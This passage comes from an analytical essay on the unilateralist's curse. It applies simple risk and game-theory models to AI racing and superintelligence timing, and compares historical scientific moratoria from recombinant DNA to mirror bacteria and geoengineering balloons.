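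People now alive have different interests too. In the same model, with the danger falling by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch once the chance of disaster is below 48%, but someone with sixty years left should wait until it is below 13%. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. He finds that giving extra weight to the worst off would probably favour launching sooner.

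His models leave out a great deal, including most people's wish for humanity to continue after they die. Someone with that wish would accept much less risk than the table suggests. The simplest model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. A launch that killed 97% of humanity and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would pass its test, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would agree to that, and the consent view explains why a higher average would not justify imposing it on them.

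Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse the view that only existing people count, though it might be part of a more plausible view. Some readers still took the paper as a case for going ahead. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summed up its message as "we should go for it", and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called it an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent.

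Even if only people now alive counted, the harm from delay would be a reason to decide quickly, but not to let one actor decide. Suppose five developers all accept the 19% limit and the real chance of disaster is 50%. If their estimates are independent and typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them thinks the danger is already below the limit. Self-interest could make this worse. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

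## The view that restraint fails when others will act anyway

Some people argue that restraint achieves nothing if somebody less careful will act anyway, and that it may even do harm by leaving the matter in worse hands. Rotblat reasoned similarly when he broke his silence because he feared a German bomb. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument for his own company, Anthropic, saying that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

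### Replaceability

Let q be the chance that someone else acts if this actor holds back. Let H_o be the expected net harm if they do it, and H_u the expected net harm if the actor does it itself. If nobody acts, there is no harm, so holding back leads to an expected harm of q × H_o. It is better than acting when

q × H_o < H_u

Suppose an actor would cause a harm of 10 by acting (H_u = 10), and someone else would cause a harm of 15 by acting instead (H_o = 15). Acting is better only if q, the probability that someone else will act if the actor holds back, exceeds two thirds. Holding back leads to an expected harm of 7.5 if q is 50% and 13.5 if q is 90%, compared with 10 from acting.

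Replaceability, q, is the probability that another actor would do the same thing if this one held back. If this actor would otherwise certainly go ahead, its restraint lowers the probability of the act by 1 − q.

Now suppose the harm is the same whoever acts. Then q × H can never be more than H, so replaceability can make restraint useless but never harmful. If H = 10 and q = 90%, holding back still prevents an expected harm of 1, and if H is human extinction, a tenth of it is an enormous amount. Even if q is 100%, holding back may delay the act. If research makes a launch 10% less dangerous every year and the rival needs three more years, a harm of 10 falls to 7.3. (Holding back may cost the actor money or prestige, but most of that goes to whoever acts instead.)

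If the content of a message to the stars matters little, the message probably does about the same harm or good whoever sends it. People who say that Earth is already detectable are therefore arguing that restraint is useless, not that it does harm.

High replaceability can also hide what a group could achieve together. Suppose each of five actors has an independent 50% chance of going ahead, so the chance that at least one acts is 97%. Any one of them can truthfully say that holding back alone would only lower that chance to 94%. But if all five held back, it would fall to zero.

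### The claim to be safer

To show that restraint does harm, its critics must also claim that the actor who holds back would have acted more safely than the others. This can be true. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that the danger from an AI system depends on how carefully its developers train and test it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. If others would do 10% more harm, acting is better once q, the probability that they act anyway, exceeds 91%. If they would do twice as much harm, the threshold falls to 50%, and if ten times as much, to 10%. Rotblat could reasonably have spoken up even if he thought a German bomb was unlikely, because he considered it so much worse than a British one.

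However, an actor has to estimate how safe it is compared with its rivals, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose five developers are equally safe, but each misjudges the comparison, typically by a factor of two in either direction. If each puts q at 50%, it will go ahead when it thinks its rivals are more than twice as dangerous. About 16% of developers would make that mistake, so if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. If each puts q at 80%, the chance is 90%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the actor who decides for everyone is now the one that most overestimates its own relative safety. According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified moving quickly by claiming to be safer, and they can't all be safer than one another.

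A careful actor also has to act before others do. If testing slows it down, it may have to give up some of the precautions that made it safer. If this raises the harm from its own action (H_u) from 10 to 14, while the harm from another actor's action (H_o) stays at 15, acting is better only when the probability that someone else will act (q) exceeds 93%.

### When acting makes others hurry

The inequality assumes that if this actor goes ahead, nobody else does. But sending a careful message to a star doesn't stop someone else from sending a careless one, and a company that launches an AI system may cause its rivals to launch theirs sooner and with less testing. Let s be the expected extra harm that others do because this actor went ahead. Holding back is then better when

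q × H_o < H_u + s

With H_u = 10 and H_o = 15, an s of 5 is enough to remove any advantage from acting, even if the others are certain to act. A one-in-three chance of provoking a second act as bad as the one the actor was trying to prevent would add that much expected harm. If the numbers were percentage risks of extinction, that chance would have to be about 37%, because extinction can happen only once.

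An actor that joins a race in order to make it safer has to consider whether joining will speed the race up. It may not be able to tell, because its rivals will also be reacting to other things.

### Expectations that make themselves true

Whether others will act depends partly on what they expect this actor to do. Suppose two actors each believe that they would do a harm of 10 and the other a harm of 15. If each thinks the other is 90% likely to act, both will try to act first, and both will seem to have predicted correctly. If each thinks the other is only 10% likely to act, both will hold back, and their predictions will again seem correct. The danger and the actors' aims are the same in both cases, and only their expectations differ. General restraint and general action can therefore each sustain themselves, and the tipping point is a two-thirds chance that the other will act.

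Restraint becomes harder to sustain as the number of actors grows. With five actors, q, the chance that at least one of the others acts, reaches two thirds when each of the other four has an independent 24% chance of acting. With twenty actors, a 6% chance each is enough. The actor most suspicious of the others is also likely to act first, which gives the rest good reason to be suspicious too.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warned that expecting a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could bring one about, because a country that races in the belief that its rival will do the same gives the rival a reason to race. They defined AGI as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. They argued that no such race was under way yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still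 moved between countries, and many leading models were openly available. This probably described governments better than companies. A year later, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### Conditional pledges and verification

An actor can lower q, the chance that someone else acts, by promising to hold back as long as the others do. Suppose a rival is 80% likely to act, and the expected harm is 12 from holding back and 10 from acting. If the promise would halve the chance that the rival acts, q falls to 40% and the expected harm from holding back falls to 6. A promise to hold back whatever happens may do less, because the rival then knows it can win without a contest.

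Conditions attached to safety commitments can also weaken restraint. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could allow all of them to relax their requirements.

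In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours. Expectations can evidently change fast, but endorsing a slowdown requires little sacrifice. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that each company could in theory have slowed down at any time, and that the companies' proposals depended on mutual cooperation and partly on regulation.

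A more convincing signal is a small sacrifice that rivals can see and copy. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic later postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. If its rivals don't respond, Anthropic loses those weeks but can still compete. But Amodei also said that only a law could ensure that most companies complied.

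Pledges work better when each side can check what the other is doing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that outside evaluators are supposed to check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to. Checking whole countries is harder, since inspectors may learn secrets. But very large training runs are difficult to hide. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a group that studied a global pause, estimates that going well beyond today's leading models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies the machines that make the most advanced chips. The group therefore proposes to stop making chips that can train new models, while still making chips that can only run approved ones. It thinks such a pause could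 last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Tan notes that verification can be dangerous. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years from being able to launch, there is no hurry. But if they report that the rival is nearly ready, the side that is behind may launch an unsafe system first because it expects to lose everything otherwise. Threats carry a similar danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but worry that a state could bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was inside.

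### Whether a greater danger slows a race

The actors discussed so far care only about the total harm. Rivals who also want to win have another reason to act, and three recent papers differ on whether a greater shared danger would make them stop.

Tan considers two identical rivals, either of which can launch AGI first. The winner gets a prize worth V if the launch is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, each rival loses D. Launching costs I, and in the simplest case the loser gets no share of the prize. The expected payoffs are

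first to launch: πV − (1 − π)D − I

beaten to it: −(1 − π)D

The possible catastrophe would harm both rivals equally, so it cancels out when a rival compares launching first with letting the other launch first. Launching first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V = 20, π = 80%, I = 8 and D = 100. The rival that launches expects to lose 12, but the one that is beaten expects to lose 20, so each tries to launch first, even though both would be better off if neither launched. If only the prize V varies, they launch whenever it is worth more than 10, although launching brings an expected gain only above 35. If D rises to 1,000, they still launch above 10, but the break-even point rises to 260. This widens the range in which they launch at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Tan predicts that even a serious accident would do little to slow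 the race, since it would mainly raise people's estimates of D.

This gets worse when each rival believes it is the safer one. Suppose each thinks its own launch has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. If an unsafe launch causes a loss of D = 100, launching first seems to prevent an expected loss of 10. That is more than the cost of launching, so each would go ahead even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls the 10 a "saviour premium" and describes it as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. It is a separate problem, because it can occur even when both rivals are equally confident in their own safety and neither's estimate is an outlier.

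Tan's main result assumes that if one rival holds back, the other will certainly launch anyway (q is 100%), and just as dangerously. With the original numbers, H_u is 12 and H_o is 20, so launching is better only if q exceeds 60%. If D is 1,000, H_u is 192 and H_o is 200, so q has to exceed 96%. When there is real doubt about what the rival will do, a greater danger therefore favours restraint, the opposite of what Tan's result suggests. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to continue.

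Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that assumption. They think no rival is certain to race whatever happens, so they take no position on what a country should do if one were. They start from a common view of the race and revise its payoffs. They lower the value of both sides racing because of the dangers, including war and loss of control. They lower the value of racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate a rival that can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. And they raise the value of mutual restraint because countries that cooperate can also work together on safety.

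| Payoff to one side | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After the revisions | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On the common view, racing is better whatever the other side does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. With the revised payoffs, each side should do whatever it expects the other to do. Racing and cooperating are equally good when the rival has a two-thirds chance of racing, though according to the paper only the order of the payoffs means much. This conclusion depends mostly on the revisions, and the increase from 3 to 5 assumes that cooperation would succeed.

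Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the stronger conclusion that if losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough, a state should pause even when its rival races. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if it paused. A safe victory is worth 1, total defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. The table gives the values of C above which a state should pause, calculated from their formulas for the case where a lead in ability matters most.

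| State | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal to its rival, loser gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Ahead, with an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, loser gets nothing | Always pauses | 1.4 |
| Behind, with a 12% chance, loser gets nothing | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When two equal states have everything at stake and C is between 1.6 and 8.9, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. If C is above 8.9, each state should pause whatever the other does. If one state is far ahead and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other races to catch up.

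The results differ from Tan's because a state that pauses can still win. Against an equal rival that races, it wins 18% of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. When C is large, that reduction is worth more than a better chance of winning. If the pausing state could never win, it would have no reason to pause against a racing rival, as in Tan's model.

A real pause probably wouldn't work like this. In the formulas one state always wins, even if both pause, so what Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium is closer to careful development than to a halt. They also assume that a moratorium removes the whole risk. If C stands for human extinction, it is surely greater than 16, so under the model every state should already have paused. No government has, which suggests that governments think the risk is much lower, doubt that pausing would reduce it, or don't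 act in their countries' long-term interest. Roussel and colleagues reply that the perceived danger is rising, and cite opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. But people can be worried without thinking that their country should stop first. The paper is also not independent support for *Against racing to AGI*, because Leonard Dung is an author of both. Two of its other authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it can be built safely.

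The size of the prize also determines whether pledges are enough. In Tan's example with D = 100, if the prize is worth between 10 and 35, neither rival wants to launch unless it expects the other to, so a pledge that both believe can hold. Between 35 and 60, launching pays even if the other side holds back, though the two together lose by it. A pledge would then need some form of enforcement. (Above 60 they gain overall, but only because Tan counts nobody except the two rivals. Everyone else would be exposed to the catastrophe too.)

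Tan suggests either sharing the prize or making the developer deposit money that it would lose by launching without a safety certificate. To remove the temptation completely, the deposit would have to be 2D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D is the cost of global ruin. Sharing the prize looks more practical. In the same example, the rivals would no longer launch below 60 if the loser were sure of about 42% of the prize. But a winner powerful enough to dominate its rival could refuse to pay, so the loser would need some guarantee before anyone had won.

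## Whether scientists' voluntary halts have held

Whether a promise to hold back works depends on the few people most tempted to break it. Scientists have made such promises, or asked one another for them, for about fifty years. Two moratoria in biology held until the scientists who had agreed to them lifted them. A warning against making gene-edited babies failed within three years. In other cases, nobody had agreed to hold back, or nobody can yet do what the scientists want to prevent.

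### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Paul Berg of Stanford University put off some of his own experiments after a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that they might endanger laboratory workers. But other researchers went ahead with their work, and by the summer of 1973 they had done the first cloning experiment. Several worried scientists then asked the president of the US National Academy of Sciences to step in.

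In April 1974 Berg and seven other scientists met and wrote an open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July. The letter asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the dangers. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine and Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) both report that everyone complied.

The conference took place seven months later, in February 1975, at Asilomar in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

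The scientists also had selfish reasons to cooperate. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that they accepted reform because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher. *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with later debates on gene editing, quotes Berg as saying that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". If one laboratory had broken the moratorium, all the others might have faced new laws, so each had a reason to make sure the others complied.

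James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, attended the 1974 meeting. By the time of the conference, he thought there was no danger and that everyone should get on with their experiments. He apparently argued for this openly but did not restart work on his own, which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' policy of complying in action while disagreeing in thought.

He was probably right about the danger. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium averted no known disaster, and it delayed useful work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at a 1973 conference on laboratory hazards, Francis Black of Yale said that safety precautions would take money and time from the search for a cure for cancer, and that scientists ought to accept some risk. But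 the moratorium lasted only seven months, and in 1974 nobody had the evidence to show who was right. Berg thinks the moratorium also won the public's trust, which helped the research go ahead without restrictive laws.

A few weeks before the Asilomar conference, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. He kept quiet because people might have thought the meeting was meant to end the moratorium so that the universities could profit, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The patent eventually earned about $255 million, but its owners stood to gain from an orderly end to the moratorium, not from a breach. People have since called for another Asilomar on subjects from nanotechnology to messages for extraterrestrials. Berg doubted that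 the approach would work where people had money at stake or disagreed deeply about ethics or religion.

Also, not everyone may have complied. Cobb writes that the Soviet delegates at Asilomar were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was massively expanding that programme when it signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. This does not prove that Soviet scientists broke the moratorium, but no outsider could have checked, so the moratorium's good record covers only scientists who worked in the open.

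### The bird flu pause

In January 2012 influenza researchers stopped work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had already done such experiments. An American advisory board had asked them, and the journals that had accepted their papers, to remove some details. The Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* reports that the researchers first announced a 60-day pause. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* reports that they wanted time to explain the work's benefits and safety to the public, and to let governments and funders review their policies.

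The pause in research on modified H5N1 viruses lasted just over a year, and nobody seems to have broken it. The 40 scientists who had agreed to it declared it over on 23 January 2013. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that they supported resuming the work only in countries that had dealt with the safety issues. The United States had not yet done so, and HealthDay's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013) notes that research there remained on hold. Collins, the director of the NIH, and Fauci, the director of its infectious disease institute, praised the researchers for allowing time to consider the implications.

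The H5N1 moratorium achieved less than the moratorium of 1974. It began after the experiments that had caused the alarm, so it could only delay further ones. The signatories also judged for themselves when its aims had been met. Fouchier said they believed it had met all its original conditions, but in their joint letter, quoted in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, they wrote that the aims had been met in some countries and were "close to being met in others".

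A joint decision gives some protection against one person's mistake, but the signatories were all influenza experts with an interest in continuing the research, and the people who would have caught an escaped virus had no part in the decision. The pause also ended first in the countries whose governments were satisfied soonest. If one of those governments had been too easily satisfied, the caution of the others would not have protected anyone from an outbreak.

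### The horsepox synthesis

No moratorium covered horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. In 2016 David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta recreated it with money from Tonix, an American drug company. Tonix's head, Seth Lederman, told NPR that the company hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine (Michigan Public, 2018). Critics feared that publishing the work would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out by 1980.

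The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) heard about the work at a meeting in November 2016, two journals rejected the paper, and another published it in January 2018. The team had reportedly obtained every national approval it needed, but those approvals came from one country's authorities, and a return of smallpox would threaten every country.

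Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist in a hundred deciding to pursue research that should be left alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently had a 1% chance of making that mistake, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would make it.

The argument applies to publishing research as well as doing it. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar distinction for gene drives, which spread altered genes through a wild population. One person could release the altered organism, and another could publish how to make it. After two journals refuse a horsepox paper, its author can try a third. If publication were harmful (V* = −1) and three editors judged the paper independently, the chance that at least one accepted it would be 40%, compared with 16% for a single editor.

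Horsepox may not have been an example of the curse, though. Journals often refuse papers for reasons other than danger. Other virologists may have left horsepox alone because they had no use for it, in which case their inaction is weak evidence about the risk. And people still disagree about whether the possible vaccine justified the publication. Still, one team, one funder and one willing journal were enough to get the virus made and the work published.

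The main penalty for synthesising horsepox was criticism, and it didn't last. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz 2020) observed that nobody seemed to notice. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein 2023) cites horsepox as an example of the danger from privately funded work. A public agency can make grants conditional on good behaviour, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA, but this has little effect on researchers funded by a company.

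### Gene-edited babies

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with heritable changes to humans until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was a broad consensus in society. The media called this a moratorium, and a member of the organising committee agreed with that description in The Conversation.

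Scientists in many places could have ignored the voluntary halt on making gene-edited babies, because the gene-editing tool CRISPR is easy to use. As far as anyone knows, nearly all of them held back. But in November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui revealed that he had altered the embryos of twin girls, allegedly to protect them from HIV. A third edited baby followed. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* mentions widespread speculation about who would be next.

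He spoke at the successor to the summit that had called for restraint. David Baltimore, who chaired the later summit's organising committee, had also been one of the scientists behind the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. Baltimore called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", according to Times Higher Education.

He Jiankui said he was proud of having helped parents who had lost hope. But a Chinese court found that he had hoped to make money from the technology, forged documents, and hidden what he was doing from patients and doctors, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. The court also said that he and two colleagues knew they were breaking Chinese regulations, Sixth Tone reports. The unilateralist's curse concerns honest mistakes, so it explains at most part of the case.

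In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, or about $430,000. Makowski reports in *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail* that he was free by April 2022. Some scientists expected the sentence to deter others, and it may have. Later summits, most recently in 2023, also opposed heritable editing, which Cobb says is illegal in most countries. The norm therefore survived the breach and may even have become stronger, though no punishment could undo the changes to the three children.

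The second condition in the 2015 statement, societal consensus, was also weak because there was no agreed way to tell when it had been met and no body to announce it. An impatient scientist could wait indefinitely, or decide privately that enough people were in favour.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would be living cells made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Nobody has made one. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They feared that such bacteria might escape immune systems and natural predators, and so spread uncontrollably. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes their appeal as a call to halt the creation of these organisms. The scientists said nobody should make mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence showed they would be safe.

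Some of the people best placed to build a mirror cell signed the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several had once regarded building one as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says they believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. But Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, says that some laboratories have named a viable mirror cell as a goal. Both may be right, since a laboratory can keep a distant goal without working towards it, but then the halt depends partly on people who have not clearly given up that goal.

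Research funders have joined the halt. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said that it will not support attempts to make mirror organisms, although Hindustan Times' *'Mirror life'* notes that the US National Science Foundation gave two related grants in 2019. ECOticias reports a similar refusal by Renaissance Philanthropy and says that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), the WHO published advice in February 2026 that distinguished useful mirror molecules from organisms that could reproduce. This distinction makes restraint much easier, because chemists can still develop drugs from mirror molecules.

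The risk remains uncertain. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, published by kz24.news, reports that British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium's unusual structure might protect it from immune systems but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The article also reports a conference on the subject in Singapore in September 2026.

So far the halt has held, but keeping it has been easy. In 2024 the scientists estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would require large investments. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that this ability was growing. The halt will be harder to keep when several groups can make a mirror bacterium and one of them thinks the danger is exaggerated.

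RAND argues that action has to come before the first successful experiment, because containment might already be impossible by that point and there are few reliable warning signs. It recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, since an agreement among allies alone could provoke competition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for governments to do more. On this view, a voluntary halt gives governments time to introduce a compulsory one.

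### Balloons of sulphur dioxide

Make Sunsets, an American startup founded in 2022, releases balloons that carry sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and sells "cooling credits" for the sunlight it claims to reflect. It had never promised to refrain from such releases. It carried out an early one in Baja California, Mexico, in 2022, according to ECOticias' *In 2022, a California startup released sulfur dioxide balloons over Mexico* (2026), though SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, gives the date as April 2023. The company had not consulted the Mexican government, which responded by announcing that it would ban all such experiments, including research.

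De la Garza (2023) reported in *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* that the company then stopped work in Mexico until it could cooperate with officials. But it was free to work elsewhere. According to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*, it now launches its balloons in California and Nevada and says it reports the launches to the federal government.

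In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Make Sunsets a demand for information (EPA, 2025). The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, later called geoengineering a "terrible idea" but said that a small release was a less clear violation of the Clean Air Act than a large one. Florida and Tennessee have banned geoengineering, according to The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’*. The company has stayed open. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that in December 2026 it had $527,318 in cash, enough for about 13 months, and had gained 36 new customers in November.

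Make Sunsets' releases are far too small to change the climate. The company spent $24,904 in November, or about $300,000 a year at that rate. Weitzman's rough estimate for cooling the whole planet is $8 billion a year, about 27,000 times as much. Make Sunsets is therefore not yet a free driver, and governments may be lenient because it does so little. Their response is still informative, because a larger operation could also move to whichever country objected least.

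Scientists who tried to work more openly have often had to stop. Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* describes a Swedish project that ended in 2021 after opposition from the Indigenous Saami people and others, and a Californian test of sea-salt spray that ended in 2024 after residents complained that nobody had consulted them. Meanwhile, the private company Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. Public opposition stopped researchers who needed public approval but had less effect on companies with private investors. The opponents may still have been right in both cases. But if only the most accountable groups hold back, the work passes to people over whom the public has less influence.

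### What makes a halt hold

The table compares the six cases. Horsepox and the balloons had no agreed halt, so for those two a breach means going ahead despite others' objections.

| Case | Who could act | Would others notice a breach? | Reward for going ahead | Main penalty | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biology laboratories | Probably, if the work was open | Discoveries and later patents | Disapproval, loss of funds, new laws | An international conference |
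| H5N1 | A small field with 40 signatories | Probably, on publication | Publications | Disapproval and loss of funds | 60 days, later adequate national rules |
| Horsepox | Specialised virus laboratories | Yes, on publication | A possible vaccine | Criticism | No halt |
| Gene-edited babies | Many laboratories and clinics | Only after the births | Fame and profit | Prison and a fine | Proven safety and a broad consensus |
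| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Perhaps too late | Prestige or a weapon | Refusal of funds | Convincing evidence of safety |
| Balloons | Almost anyone, on a small scale | Yes, the company advertises them | Modest sales | Local bans and an inquiry | No halt |

Several conditions favored the moratoria on recombinant DNA and H5N1. The researchers worked in small fields and depended on the same few funders and journals. They also expected to resume their work, so breaking the halt would have gained them only a few months. Scientists are mostly rewarded for publishing first, and publishing the halted work would have revealed the breach. This deterrent is much weaker when the reward is a commercial product or a weapon, because the work can stay secret for longer.

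Visibility helps only if people notice in time and can do something about it. Everyone can see what Make Sunsets is doing, but so far nobody with authority over its launches has stopped them. The authorities imposed a severe penalty over the gene-edited babies, but only after the births. Punishment after an act that could end in catastrophe is useful mainly as a threat, and the threat does little to deter someone who expects the act to turn out well and everyone to be grateful.

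A clear exit condition makes a halt easier to keep, since people are more willing to wait for a meeting with a set date than for a consensus that may never arrive. It also limits what is lost if the danger turns out to be imaginary, as it did with recombinant DNA. But some halts would have to be permanent, including one on work to create mirror bacteria if they are as dangerous as the scientists fear.

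A halt is much less likely to hold if it lasts longer or if more groups could break it, even when those groups are equally conscientious. Suppose each capable group independently has a 1% chance of breaking a halt in any year. With 40 groups, a one-year halt has a 67% chance of holding. With 100 groups, a three-year halt has a 5% chance. Geneticists could therefore have been as conscientious as flu researchers and still have failed to maintain their halt.

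A permanent halt is less likely to hold. With ten capable groups, the chance of going fifty years without a breach would be less than 1%. If laws, funding rules and controls on materials reduced each group's yearly chance of breaking the halt to 0.1%, that figure would rise to 61%. Promises alone are unlikely to reduce the risk that far, which is a good reason to treat the present restraint on mirror bacteria as temporary protection.

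Agreement may also be harder to reach now than it was in 1975. The first Asilomar conference had to settle one limited question, and almost everyone there came from a similar background. Cobb describes a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 of 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities. They produced 27 statements, each needing the support of only about 30 people. Such a meeting represents those at risk much better, but it is less likely to produce one rule that everyone accepts.

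### What six cases cannot show

These few cases are not a fair sample of dangerous research, since they are well known because of a dramatic agreement or a scandal. Even if half of all moratoria failed, two in a row would hold 25% of the time. The successful ones also differed from the others in several ways at once, so it is unclear whether the short duration, the shared funders or the exit condition mattered most.

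It is equally hard to know what people would have done without a halt. Some of the 40 flu researchers may have had no relevant experiment planned for 2012. Their compliance would then be weak evidence of how they would have behaved if tempted to run one.

Secret breaches do not appear in the record. The gene-edited babies became a scandal after He Jiankui announced them himself. A researcher who kept such work secret might still be counted as having complied. States can hide much more than individuals can. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the treaty against biological weapons came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Governments had negotiated the treaty and it was legally binding, yet one of its main signatories was already violating it on an enormous scale.

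The record also leaves out dangerous experiments that scientists decided not to attempt. Historians know about Berg's first decision to wait because he was famous and the dispute became public. A less prominent scientist who dropped a dangerous idea after talking to a colleague would probably have left no trace. Leaving out such cases may make restraint seem to fail more often than it does, while leaving out undiscovered breaches has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which group is larger.

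## Sending messages to extraterrestrial civilisations

The record of messages sent to extraterrestrial civilisations is probably fairly complete, because senders usually want publicity. According to Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI*, there were about a dozen messages in the forty years after the first, in 1974. In the best-documented cases, a few enthusiasts and whoever controlled the transmitter decided together to send the message.

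### Who sent the messages and who decided

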